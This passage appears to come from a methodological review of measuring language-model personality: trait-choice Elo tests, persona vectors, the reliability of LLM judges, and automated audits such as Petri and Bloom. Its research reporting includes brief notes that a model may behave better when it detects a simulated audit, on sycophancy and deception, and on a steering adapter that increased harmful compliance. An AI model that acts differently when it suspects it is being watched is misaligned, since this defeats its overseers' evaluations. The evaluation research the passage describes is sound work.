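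For a trait that wins a share p of its n pairings, the standard error in Elo points is approximately

SE = (400 / ln 10) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With n = 142 and p = 0.5, the error is 173.7 / 5.96, or about 29 points, compared with 19 in the original test. It rises to nearly 50 points for a trait that wins 90% of the time. Reducing the error at even odds to 10 points would take about 87,000 replies from each model.

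The difference between two models' scores on one trait includes the error in both scores, so its standard error is about 41 points, and a difference below 80 could easily be chance. How far an error moves a trait in one model's ranking depends on how close together the scores are. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, about eight traits lie within any stretch of 29 points near the middle, so an error of 29 points moves a trait there by about eight places. If the standard deviation is 100 points, the same error moves it by about 17 places.

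This noise does not explain the overall similarity of the models, because independent errors make rankings look less alike. For instance, if two models' scores each had a standard deviation of 100 points, a true correlation of 0.83 would appear as about 0.76. Noise does not explain the strong disagreement about "poetic" and "playful" either. The average disagreement in the middle band, where differences between neighbouring ranks are meaningless, is harder to interpret. It is 22.5 places, which would fall to about 21 after correcting for eight places of noise, but to about 15 after correcting for 17.

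These calculations cover only random sampling error. Krishna and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs, which would have included the other sources of noise, such as the order of the Elo updates and replies that show neither trait. A human check in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how common such replies are. Four annotators read 100 replies from models instructed to express one end of a trait scale and saw a clear end in 79%. The sample deliberately included some doubtful cases, so the share of replies with a clear end might be higher in an ordinary run.

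Suppose 21% of replies in the choice test were similarly unclear and the judge guessed on those. A trait that the model picked 75% of the time would win 0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.5, or about 70%, of its pairings. The Elo gap would shrink from 191 points to 145 while the standard error stayed about the same, so the test would need more trials to detect the same preference.

Noise and weak preferences also complicate a finding about creativity. Krishna and colleagues compared the average score of 15 "Assistant" traits, such as "focused" and "objective", with that of 17 "Creative" traits, such as "poetic" and "humorous". Every model scored higher on the Assistant traits. The models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral had Creative scores closest to the neutral 1,000, and Krishna and colleagues call these models more creative. They also found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's creativity and how tightly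 its scores clustered around the centre.

The scoring nearly guarantees that correlation. If all the models rank Creative traits below Assistant traits, the model with the weakest preferences will have the Creative score nearest to 1,000. A model that ignored the system prompt or chose at random would score about 1,000 on every trait and so count as the most creative. The relative ranks of particular traits, such as a high rank for "poetic", are better evidence that a model is creative than a Creative average closer to 1,000.

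### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

"Patient" ranked 62 places higher for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-4o, and "conservative" ranked 61 places higher. "Idealistic" fell by 62 places, "nostalgic" by 52 and "enthusiastic" by 47. The largest drop was in "poetic", from 29th to 124th. The two models' rankings still had a correlation of 0.831. The correlation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was higher, at 0.906, so by this measure GPT-5.1 was more like a competitor's model than OpenAI's earlier one.

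Converting ranks into points helps show which of these changes exceed the noise. The conversion depends on the spread of the scores, which must be fairly wide for GPT-5.1. Its 17 Creative traits averaged 757, and even if those were its lowest-scoring traits, a normal distribution would need a standard deviation of about 145 points to produce that average. The table assumes that both models had the same standard deviation, either 150 or 200 points.

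| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 | Approximate change, spread of 150 | Approximate change, spread of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic | 29 | 124 | −288 | −384 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 | +197 | +263 |
| Structured | 9 | 1 | +171 | +227 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 | −125 | −167 |

With 144 traits to compare, some will change a lot by chance. A threshold of about 150 points, or 3.6 standard errors, keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. The changes in "poetic" and "patient" pass it under both assumptions, as do those in "conservative" and "idealistic" by smaller margins. "Nostalgic" and "enthusiastic" may pass only if the spread is wide. The rise in "structured" is uncertain despite its size in the table, because scores at the very top have larger standard errors, which puts the threshold there closer to 250 points. The fall in "mystical" is also uncertain.

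Outside evidence is consistent with the direction of the changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical. Krishna and colleagues also cite OpenAI's tests, in which sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Those figures come from the announcement of GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1, and complaints about coldness don't measure any particular trait. Still, this evidence would have made it hard to believe a test that found GPT-5.1 more poetic and enthusiastic than GPT-4o.

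### A base model or a chat model as judge

Krishna and colleagues describe their judge as a "relatively unbiased, base model judge". A base model has not gone through post-training, so they hoped it would not share an assistant's preferences. They write in a footnote that they chose GLM 4.5 Air as the state of the art in base models.

However, GLM 4.5 Air is the name of a post-trained model. Its developer, Z.ai, lists "GLM-4.5-Air" and "GLM-4.5-Air-Base" as separate downloads in *GLM-4.5*, and the model card *GLM-4.5-Air* describes a hybrid reasoning model with a thinking mode, for use in agents. Krishna and colleagues never mention the Base version. Maiya and colleagues had used GLM 4.5 Air to role-play personas, which also suggests that the judge was the post-trained version. So the judge was probably a chat model, though a record of the exact checkpoint could show otherwise.

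If so, the study loses its main protection against bias. A judge with an assistant's habits might name "structured" or "analytical" whenever a reply has headings and numbered points, even if the model had picked "warm". Most assistants write such replies to many kinds of request, so this error would raise the same traits for all nine models and increase every correlation between them. Krishna and colleagues left other GLM models out of the study because judges may favour their own family, but this doesn't remove bias from habits that assistants from different companies share.

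Researchers could measure this error directly. Two of the nine models, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen model, write out their reasoning before they answer. When the chosen trait appears in that reasoning, researchers can compare it with the judge's verdict. They could then have a second judge check the replies of all nine models, using either a model from another company or the real Base version of GLM 4.5 Air with a few worked examples in its prompt.

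### What the 144 words cover

A list for comparing models should contain the traits on which models differ. The large disagreements about "poetic" and "playful" show that this one contains some of them. But it has no words for honesty, evasiveness or preachiness, which users might notice when they switch models. Two models could differ greatly in how often they dodge a question and still have nearly identical rankings.

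Synonyms in the list also affect the correlation. The list includes "structured", "systematic", "methodical", "disciplined", "logical", "rational" and "analytical", so two models that both favour orderly replies agree on seven words. If the list had one word for orderliness and seven for kinds of humour, the same two models could have a much lower correlation. The mean of 0.763 therefore depends on the choice of words as well as on the models.

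Other words have several meanings. "Conservative" can mean cautious or politically right-wing, and "cool" can mean calm, fashionable or unfriendly. Krishna and colleagues count the rise of "conservative" in GPT-5.1 as part of a more professional character. This is plausible, but a model and the judge might interpret the word differently.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a list of 240 traits and a check that the 144-word list lacks. For each trait, a frontier model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only traits for which enough of the paired scores differed by at least 50 points. This removes traits that a model can't express or a judge can't recognise. Applying the check to the 144-word list would probably remove "organic" and "universal", whose scores may be mostly noise,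 but it wouldn't ensure that the remaining words cover what matters.

### Loaded words and unprompted behaviour

"Sycophantic" both describes a behaviour and condemns it. A model trained to avoid flattery may learn to reject the word more thoroughly than the behaviour. It might pick "blunt" over "sycophantic" in the test but still praise a user's mediocre business plan when nobody has mentioned either word. The behaviour therefore needs separate measurement, because a trait ranking cannot reveal how often a model gives sycophantic replies. Even a rate just under 6%, as in OpenAI's figures, would be roughly one reply in 17.

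The list's milder words for related behaviour, such as "agreeable", "encouraging" and "deferential", offer a partial check. If a model ranks "sycophantic" near the bottom and "agreeable" near the top, it may be rejecting the insulting word rather than the behaviour. A better test would replace the words with neutral descriptions, such as "tends to praise the user's ideas", and compare the results. "Foolish", "arrogant" and "credulous" are also insults, while "structured" and "precise" are compliments for an assistant. So some of the agreement at both ends of the ranking may show only that the nine models have learned which words are compliments.

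Even when the trait word is neutral, a model's choice measures its willingness to adopt the trait when a prompt offers it. A model might never write in a mystical voice by default but choose "mystical" over "arrogant" every time. A model that is often humorous without prompting could reject "humorous" in most pairings because it interprets the word as an instruction to tell jokes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) argues that prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviours a model expresses, hides or resists. It audits open-weight models with persona vectors, the kind of activation direction used in steering. That method requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT-5.1 or Claude.

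Prompts with very little framing are another way to observe default behaviour. In *Convergent Form, Divergent Voice*, Tenner and Tenner (2026) gave two types of these prompts to 26 models from six developers. Their study broadens the evidence on differences between models but can't confirm the trait rankings, because they didn't offer the models pairs of traits. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 144-word test on later models, so its findings apply to the models of early 2026. Krishna and colleagues also tested only first replies, and a model's character may change over a longer conversation.

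### Measuring trained Big Five traits

Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, replaced the long word list with the Big Five, broad factors that psychologists use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' training pipeline to make two adapters for each factor, one to amplify it and one to suppress it. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights. Multiplying those changes by a number strengthens, weakens or reverses their effect, so they could test whether a measured trait rises and falls with the size of the change.

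A judge, calibrated against a panel validated by humans, scored how strongly free text expressed each factor. Separately, the models answered multiple-choice questions about their own traits. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, increasing an adapter's scale mostly moved its target trait steadily in the intended direction. The full set of judge tests covered only Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence for the larger models depends more on self-report.

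Scoring each factor separately avoids the zero-sum property of Elo, but the scores still need a reference point. If a model already scores 2 for openness on a scale from −4 to 4, it can rise by only 2 points but fall by 6, so an amplifier will look weaker than an equally effective suppressor. To correct for this, *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), a set of unpublished notes by another group, divides each change by the room left on the scale. The same group retrained the ten adapters on Qwen3.5-4B. According to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, all ten moved their target trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. The notes have no named author, so this is only weak support.

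Baines and colleagues also included a control that the nine-model study lacked. They trained an adapter on a constitution that called for no change in any of the five factors. When users wrongly objected to a correct answer, this adapter still changed the rate of needless apologies by nearly as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Without the control, a researcher would have credited the amplifier's whole effect to agreeableness. Adapters trained on replies from DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GLM 4.5 Air behaved essentially the same, which makes it less likely that the trained traits are peculiar to GLM's style.

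The adapters affected behaviour as well as trait scores. As expected, suppressing neuroticism reduced Gemma 3 27B's expressions of frustration over impossible puzzles. Less predictably, suppressing agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. The constitution had defined agreeableness to include altruism as well as trust and compliance, so the suppressor may have removed concern for others along with deference. The 144-word list doesn't define words like "agreeable", so each model could interpret that word in any of these senses.

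Baines and colleagues also looked for traits without naming them in advance. Llama 3.1 8B took part in 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each and answered 72 two-option questions after each one. A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together, produced four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These factors partly reappeared in other models. The 144 words include several for tone and caution and a few for didacticism, such as "pedantic", but no close match for taking the initiative in a conversation. However, the factors describe how one model varies between conversations, and the traits that best separate commercial models from each other could be different.

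## Scoring trait expression with a judge model

In the trait-choice test, the judge only names which of two traits a model picked. A judge can also rate how strongly a reply expresses a single trait, as Baines and colleagues' judge did for the Big Five. The result then depends on how the judge uses a numerical scale. Research on persona vectors relies heavily on such ratings and includes some checks of them.

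### The persona-vector pipeline

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data. Their method starts by turning a trait's name and a short description into contrasting instructions, test questions and a rubric for the judge.

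Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models, which don't follow system prompts. Their prompts describe a character named Alex, and the model continues a sentence about him, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers prepare five pairs of descriptions. In each pair, one description gives Alex the trait and the other gives him its opposite.
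2. The model continues 20 opening sentences under each description.
3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. The researchers keep only coherent continuations that express the intended character, with a threshold of 50 on both scores.
4. They average the activations on each side and subtract: v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the average with the trait and h⁻ the average with its opposite.
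5. They add a multiple of v to the model's activations while it continues 20 new, neutral sentences, ten times each. The judge scores these continuations, and the rise in the average score measures the vector's effect.

The last step can also be used without the added vector to test any model for a trait. To find out whether fine-tuning made an assistant more sycophantic, a researcher can ask it neutral questions before and after the training and compare the judge's average scores.

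Researchers can also monitor the trait by calculating how far the model's activations point in the vector's direction (h·v/‖v‖), which requires no judge at test time. However, the two measures are not independent, because the researchers used the judge to select the text from which they computed the vector, and used its scores as their evidence that steering with the vector works.

The separate coherence score matters because steering can damage a model's writing. One steered continuation scored 90.9 for evil but only 18.8 for coherence. It opened with advice to kill people and drifted into an unrelated shooting. Judged by the trait score alone, it would look much like the output of a consistently malicious character.

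Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added random directions of the same size, and vectors computed after shuffling the labels. Neither raised the evil score, so the judge isn't simply rating damaged text as evil. The sycophancy score fell in eight of ten such comparisons, which suggests that this score depends partly on something more general about the writing.

### What an average score means

An average evil score of 10 could come from replies that are all faintly malicious, or from one thoroughly malicious reply in ten. The spread of the scores helps to distinguish these cases. For scores between 0 and 100 with an average of m, the standard deviation can't exceed

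√(m × (100 − m))

and it reaches this maximum only if every score is either 0 or 100. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a second judge, one set of steered continuations had an average evil score of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 30.0. The maximum for that average is 30.5. Nearly all the scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 100, so the average mostly reflects how often the model wrote something malicious. DeepSeek had used a scale of 0 to 100 almost like a yes-or-no question.

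A spread this wide also makes the average imprecise. With 200 independent continuations, the standard error would be 30/√200, or about 2.1 points. But ten continuations of one sentence are likely to resemble each other. If all ten always got the same score, there would be only 20 independent scores and the standard error would be 6.7 points.

The vectors also compared differently under the second judge. The researchers had extracted evil vectors from three formats of text (descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories) and from all three combined. The table shows the average rise in the evil score over unsteered text.

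| Source of the vector | Rise according to GPT-4.1-mini | Rise according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Dialogues | 9.9 | 19.2 |
| Stories | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| Combined | 12.4 | 17.3 |

The dialogue vector had the smallest effect according to GPT-4.1-mini and the largest according to DeepSeek. Every vector worked under both judges, and in that sense Moskvoretskii and colleagues are right to describe the pattern as qualitatively the same. But a researcher looking for the most effective vector would choose a different one depending on the judge. The steered text also differed slightly between the two runs, because each judge had filtered the text used to build its own vectors.

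Changing the judge hardly changed the vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was at least 0.93 between the two judges' vectors for the same trait, but below 0.5 between evil vectors from different text formats. The vectors can be this similar even if the judges' ratings of individual continuations differ, because the ratings only determine which continuations are kept, and averaging then dilutes any mistakes.

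A single score also combines different forms of a trait, so two models could have the same evil score even if one is ruthless about money and the other enjoys cruelty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had another model sort evil continuations into four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Vectors from descriptions produced more revenge for wounded pride, while those from dialogues produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

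### Checking the judge on extreme cases

To check the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against people, the researchers had two human raters compare pairs of continuations. The judge had scored one continuation in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. The table shows how often each rater agreed with the judge about which continuation expressed more of the trait.

| Trait | First human rater | Second human rater |
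|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 (93%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Sycophantic | 27 of 30 (90%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Impolite | 28 of 30 (93%) | 37 of 38 (97%) |
| Humorous | 26 of 30 (87%) | 79 of 92 (86%) |

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for 28 out of 30 runs from about 79% to 98%. The larger limitation is that the pairs were easy, since the judge's two scores always differed by more than 50 points.

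Suppose a person's ratings scatter around the judge's with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the person's ratings of two texts then has a standard deviation of about 28 points. If the judge's scores for the two texts are 60 points apart, the person will put them in the same order about 98% of the time. If the scores are 10 points apart, agreement drops to about 64%. A judge can therefore agree well with people on extreme pairs but poorly in the middle of the scale.

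The middle of the scale matters because the pipeline's cut-off is 50, where the human check has no data. Researchers also want to detect small changes, such as a model becoming slightly more flattering after an update. The judge's prompt defines 0 as "trait absent" and 100 as "trait strongly present" but doesn't describe the scores in between. One steered continuation about how a refrigerator works turned into an argument over whether the appliance was a freezer or an icebox, and it scored 39.6 for humour. That score could mean that the text was mildly funny or that the judge couldn't classify it.

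Some high scores are questionable too. In one prompt, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered model wrote that Alex "would be told that it was", that his clients were all happy and that they loved him. The judge gave this continuation 79.2 for sycophancy, although Alex flatters nobody in it. The cheerful tone may have raised the score. Checking for such cases would require people to score a random sample of continuations from the whole scale.

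### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, has the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. In the pairwise check of the evil scores, guessing would also give 50%, so agreement of 93% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87.

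Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used kappa in an audit of about 541,000 judgements by 21 judges from nine providers. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has answers with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. For every judge, kappa was about 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (first answer better, second better, tie), but chance agreement at that rate explains only a small part of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% raw agreement, which would give a kappa of 0.77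 if chance agreement were one third, but its reported kappa was 0.51.

The rest probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that human raters called a tie, whereas kappa presumably includes them. If so, the judges did well when people had a clear preference but much worse when people had none. In trait scoring, a similar judge could tell a flattering reply from a blunt one but couldn't recognise when two replies were about equally flattering.

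The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, where it scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. A good result on one benchmark is thus weak evidence that a judge will do well on another, and even weaker evidence that it will do well on a trait neither covers.

### Position, length and self-preference

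A judge comparing two replies may show position bias, which means favouring a reply because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69% of the time.

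The last two judges were extremely consistent, with test-retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988. A judge can be this consistent while ignoring the content, for example by always picking the first reply. Norman and colleagues also ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes repeated verdicts more likely. Earlier studies that they cite found the same verdict on a repeat more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

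A judge that rates one reply at a time can't be biased by the order in which replies are shown. Its consistency can still mislead, because a judge that gave every reply a 70 for warmth would agree perfectly with itself without distinguishing warm replies from cold ones.

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer replies whatever their content. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn that this result covers only one rubric for comparing answers. In trait scoring, length can matter even without such a preference. A long reply has more room for a flattering sentence, so a judge that looks for any sign of sycophancy will tend to find more of it in long replies. Comparing replies of similar length would help to separate sycophancy from length.

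Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from the same model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Self-preference raises the score in a quality rating, but its effect on a trait rating would depend on whether the trait is desirable. A judge might overrate its own replies for honesty and underrate them for sycophancy. It might also miss a habit it shares. If its own replies usually open with praise, for example, it may score such openings as normal politeness.

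Self-preference is hard to distinguish from general leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to mark answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro as correct or incorrect. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were incorrect answers marked as correct, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest this may reflect a preference for its own provider. But all the answers came from the same model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may just be lenient towards all models. Answers from a second provider would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

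### Rating scales and prompts

The choice of scale can affect a judge's ratings beyond changing their units. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores due to real differences between items rather than to raters or random error. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently more generous than another.

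Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The differences are small, so the persona-vector researchers' choice of 0 to 100 is probably not a serious problem. Agreement varied much more with the type of item, as these results for the scale of 0 to 5 show.

| Benchmark | What the raters assessed | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the model panel | Agreement between the panels |
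|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 |

When Li and colleagues pooled all the items, the model panel's reliability was 0.944, which hides the panel's weak results on the last two benchmarks, an effect they call a "reliability illusion". Trait studies can produce the same illusion by pooling replies from a deliberately evil character with replies from an ordinary assistant. The large difference between the two groups makes the judges look reliable even if they disagree about every reply within each group.

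A panel's average rating is also more reliable than a single judge's. If the average of six judges has reliability r, one judge has reliability r/(6 − 5r), which is 0.81 for ToxiGen but only 0.22 for MT-Bench. Most trait studies use a single judge, so these are the figures relevant to them.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing to separate the properties of the judge from those of the text. Item response theory assumes that each reply has an underlying value θ on the quality being rated. The probability that a judge gives the reply a rating of at least k is

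P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where βₖ is the threshold for that rating and α shows how sharply the judge distinguishes replies on either side of it. Suppose that a reply's warmth is one unit above the threshold for a rating of 4. A judge with an α of 2 will rate it 4 or higher 88% of the time, but a judge with an α of 0.5 will do so only 62% of the time. Both judges are equally strict, and the second is just less able to tell warm replies from cool ones.

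Choi and colleagues fitted this model to seven judges' ratings under four versions of each prompt: the original and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They tested whether the relation between ratings and underlying values stayed stable across the versions, and whether at least 70% of the variance in the estimated values reflected real differences rather than estimation error. No judge passed both tests on every criterion.

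More detailed instructions usually made the ratings more stable. With a detailed prompt and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's variation across prompt versions fell from 0.28 to 0.01 when it rated the naturalness of dialogue. The highest acceptable value was 0.10. But Llama 4 Scout's variation rose from 0.33 to 0.53 when it rated coherence. Ratings on a five-point scale generally separated the replies better than ratings on a three-point scale, but a seven-point scale did not consistently improve on the five-point one.

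These tests assess reliability and can't show that θ is the quality the researcher meant to measure. When the same judges rated images, 80% to 96% of the variance in their estimated values reflected real differences by this measure, yet their ratings barely correlated with human ratings. The judges were apparently consistent in measuring something other than what people had rated. A trait judge that responded to cheerfulness instead of sycophancy could pass these tests too.

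### From answer quality to traits

These audits mostly concern the quality of answers, so their numbers can't be used as error rates for a trait judge. Of the qualities they cover, toxicity is the closest to a trait, because it describes the manner of a text. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate 521 sentences for toxicity and 501 for sentiment, using 12 combinations of prompt and scale. They converted the models' ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with average human ratings.

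The judges' average scores were fairly close to the human ones, differing by 0.16 points for toxicity and 0.07 for sentiment. Two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, scored toxicity too low by 1.03 and 0.82 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages. For individual sentences, the typical error in toxicity was more than half a point in 83% of the judge designs, compared with 3% for sentiment. People also agreed less with each other about toxicity, so part of the error may come from the human ratings.

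Changing only the scale shifted some judges' toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points. Most of the shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which the judges overrated toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read 0 as neutral. A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 is in effect giving it a 4 on the scale of 1 to 7. The same problem could affect any trait that can be absent but has no real opposite. A scale centred on 0 is a poor choice for evil, though it suits extraversion, where 0 can mean neither outgoing nor reserved.

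No judge was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the toxicity designs but ranked as low as ninth in two others. Averaging three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the models' biases were unrelated, the expected reduction would be about 42%, so most of the bias seems to be specific to each model. A panel of judges from different developers is therefore a fairly cheap way to improve trait scoring as well.

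Judging other traits takes more than an impression of manner. To recognise sycophancy, a judge often has to know whether the user was wrong or whether a business plan deserved the praise it got. JudgeBench is relevant here because its labels concern correctness, and the 21 judges differed more on it than on either of the other benchmarks. A judge could rate warmth very well but miss sycophancy in a conversation about tax law because it doesn't know the law. Ideally, each trait would have its own comparison with human raters, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study of 25 models.

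### Automated audits over many turns

A single reply can show only a little of a model's disposition. For example, a model may correct a user's mistake at first but give in after the third objection. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that tests models in longer conversations. Researchers write a short seed instruction describing what they want to investigate. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the finished transcript on several dimensions, including deception and sycophancy.

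The first trial of Petri covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Anthropic has since used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Petri gives a broad profile of a model. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for studying one behaviour more closely. It generates scenarios for any behaviour a researcher specifies and reports how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is, which avoids the ambiguity of a single average. The published results cover four behaviours in 16 models.

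Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. The correlation is useful evidence, but it can't show whether the judge consistently scores too high. If people label four transcripts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect. Yet with a threshold of 4, the judge would find the behaviour in all four transcripts, while people would find it in only one. Separating intentionally misaligned models from ordinary ones is also an easy test, much like comparing continuations from opposite ends of the evil scale.

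According to Anthropic, Petri passes the most concerning transcripts to people, who can dismiss false alarms. This review doesn't reveal what the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts for deception and people confirm 45 of them. Then 90% of its flags are correct, but if another 45 deceptive transcripts are among the 950 that nobody read, it has missed half of the cases. To estimate the share it missed, people also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

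Longer conversations also add variation that fixed questions don't have. The auditor reacts to what the model says, so two models tested with the same seed instruction can end up in different conversations. If one of them scores higher for sycophancy, the auditor may have pressed it harder. Repeating each seed several times, with more than one auditor, would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

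A model may also detect that the user and tools are simulated and behave better than usual, like the wire in Martin's example that is live only during a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios, along with measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

Self-preference is a particular concern when a Claude model judges other Claude models. An outside summary of the tool, *Petri*, describes a partial remedy used in tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored the transcripts from 362 scenarios, and the final score was the average. If only the Claude judge favoured Claude Mythos Preview, and did so by 0.6 points, the average would change by 0.2. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all three judges share, such as a tendency to overlook polite flattery.

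## Measuring assigned personas by judgement and by choice

When a prompt tells a model to play a kind character and a judge rates its replies as kind, the rating could reflect the character, the model playing it, or how well the model follows instructions. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by giving the same personas to several models and comparing prompted personas with trained ones. Another approach is to test behaviour the prompt doesn't mention.

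### How EigenBench works

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) scores models on traits that have no answer key. The models judge one another against a constitution, and a model's judgements count for more if the others rate it highly. Each model can have a persona prompt, so Claude 4 Sonnet as a Taoist and Claude 4 Sonnet as a corporate assistant count as two models.

Each comparison has four steps:

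1. A program draws a scenario, usually a question from the online forum AskReddit, and two models answer it without seeing the constitution.
2. A judge from the same group of models reads the constitution and writes a reflection on each reply. It doesn't know which models wrote them.
3. For each criterion in the constitution, the judge picks the better reply or declares a tie. One criterion for kindness favours the reply that "seems motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern".
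4. The judge repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order. If it now picks the other reply, the program records a tie.

In an example from Chang and colleagues' slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, two models answered the question of how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces, while Grok 4 said that extinction wasn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, as the judge, preferred Grok's reply for its compassion and goodwill.

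Judges may understand kindness differently, so the method fits two lists of numbers to the results. Each judge i has a "lens" uᵢ, which represents what it pays attention to, and each answering model j has a "disposition" vⱼ. The strength of model j in the eyes of judge i is sᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ·vⱼ). When judge i compares models j and k, the probabilities of a win for j, a win for k and a tie are in the proportions

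sᵢⱼ : sᵢₖ : λᵢ√(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ)

where λᵢ is the judge's tendency to declare ties. This is the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. If j has a strength of 4, k has a strength of 1 and λ is 1, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 2. The judge then prefers j 57% of the time, prefers k 14% of the time and declares a tie 29% of the time.

A persona prompt can change a model's lens, or how it judges, as well as its replies. Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and had them judge one another's kindness. The lenses ranged from those of secular figures such as Richard Feynman and Lenin to those of religious figures such as Pope Francis. Martin Luther King's persona scored highest for kindness, and Lenin's and Nietzsche's scored lowest.

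The fitted model also gives the probability that a judge would pick each model's reply as the best of all. These probabilities form the judge's row in a "trust matrix" T, and each row adds up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models have this matrix:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
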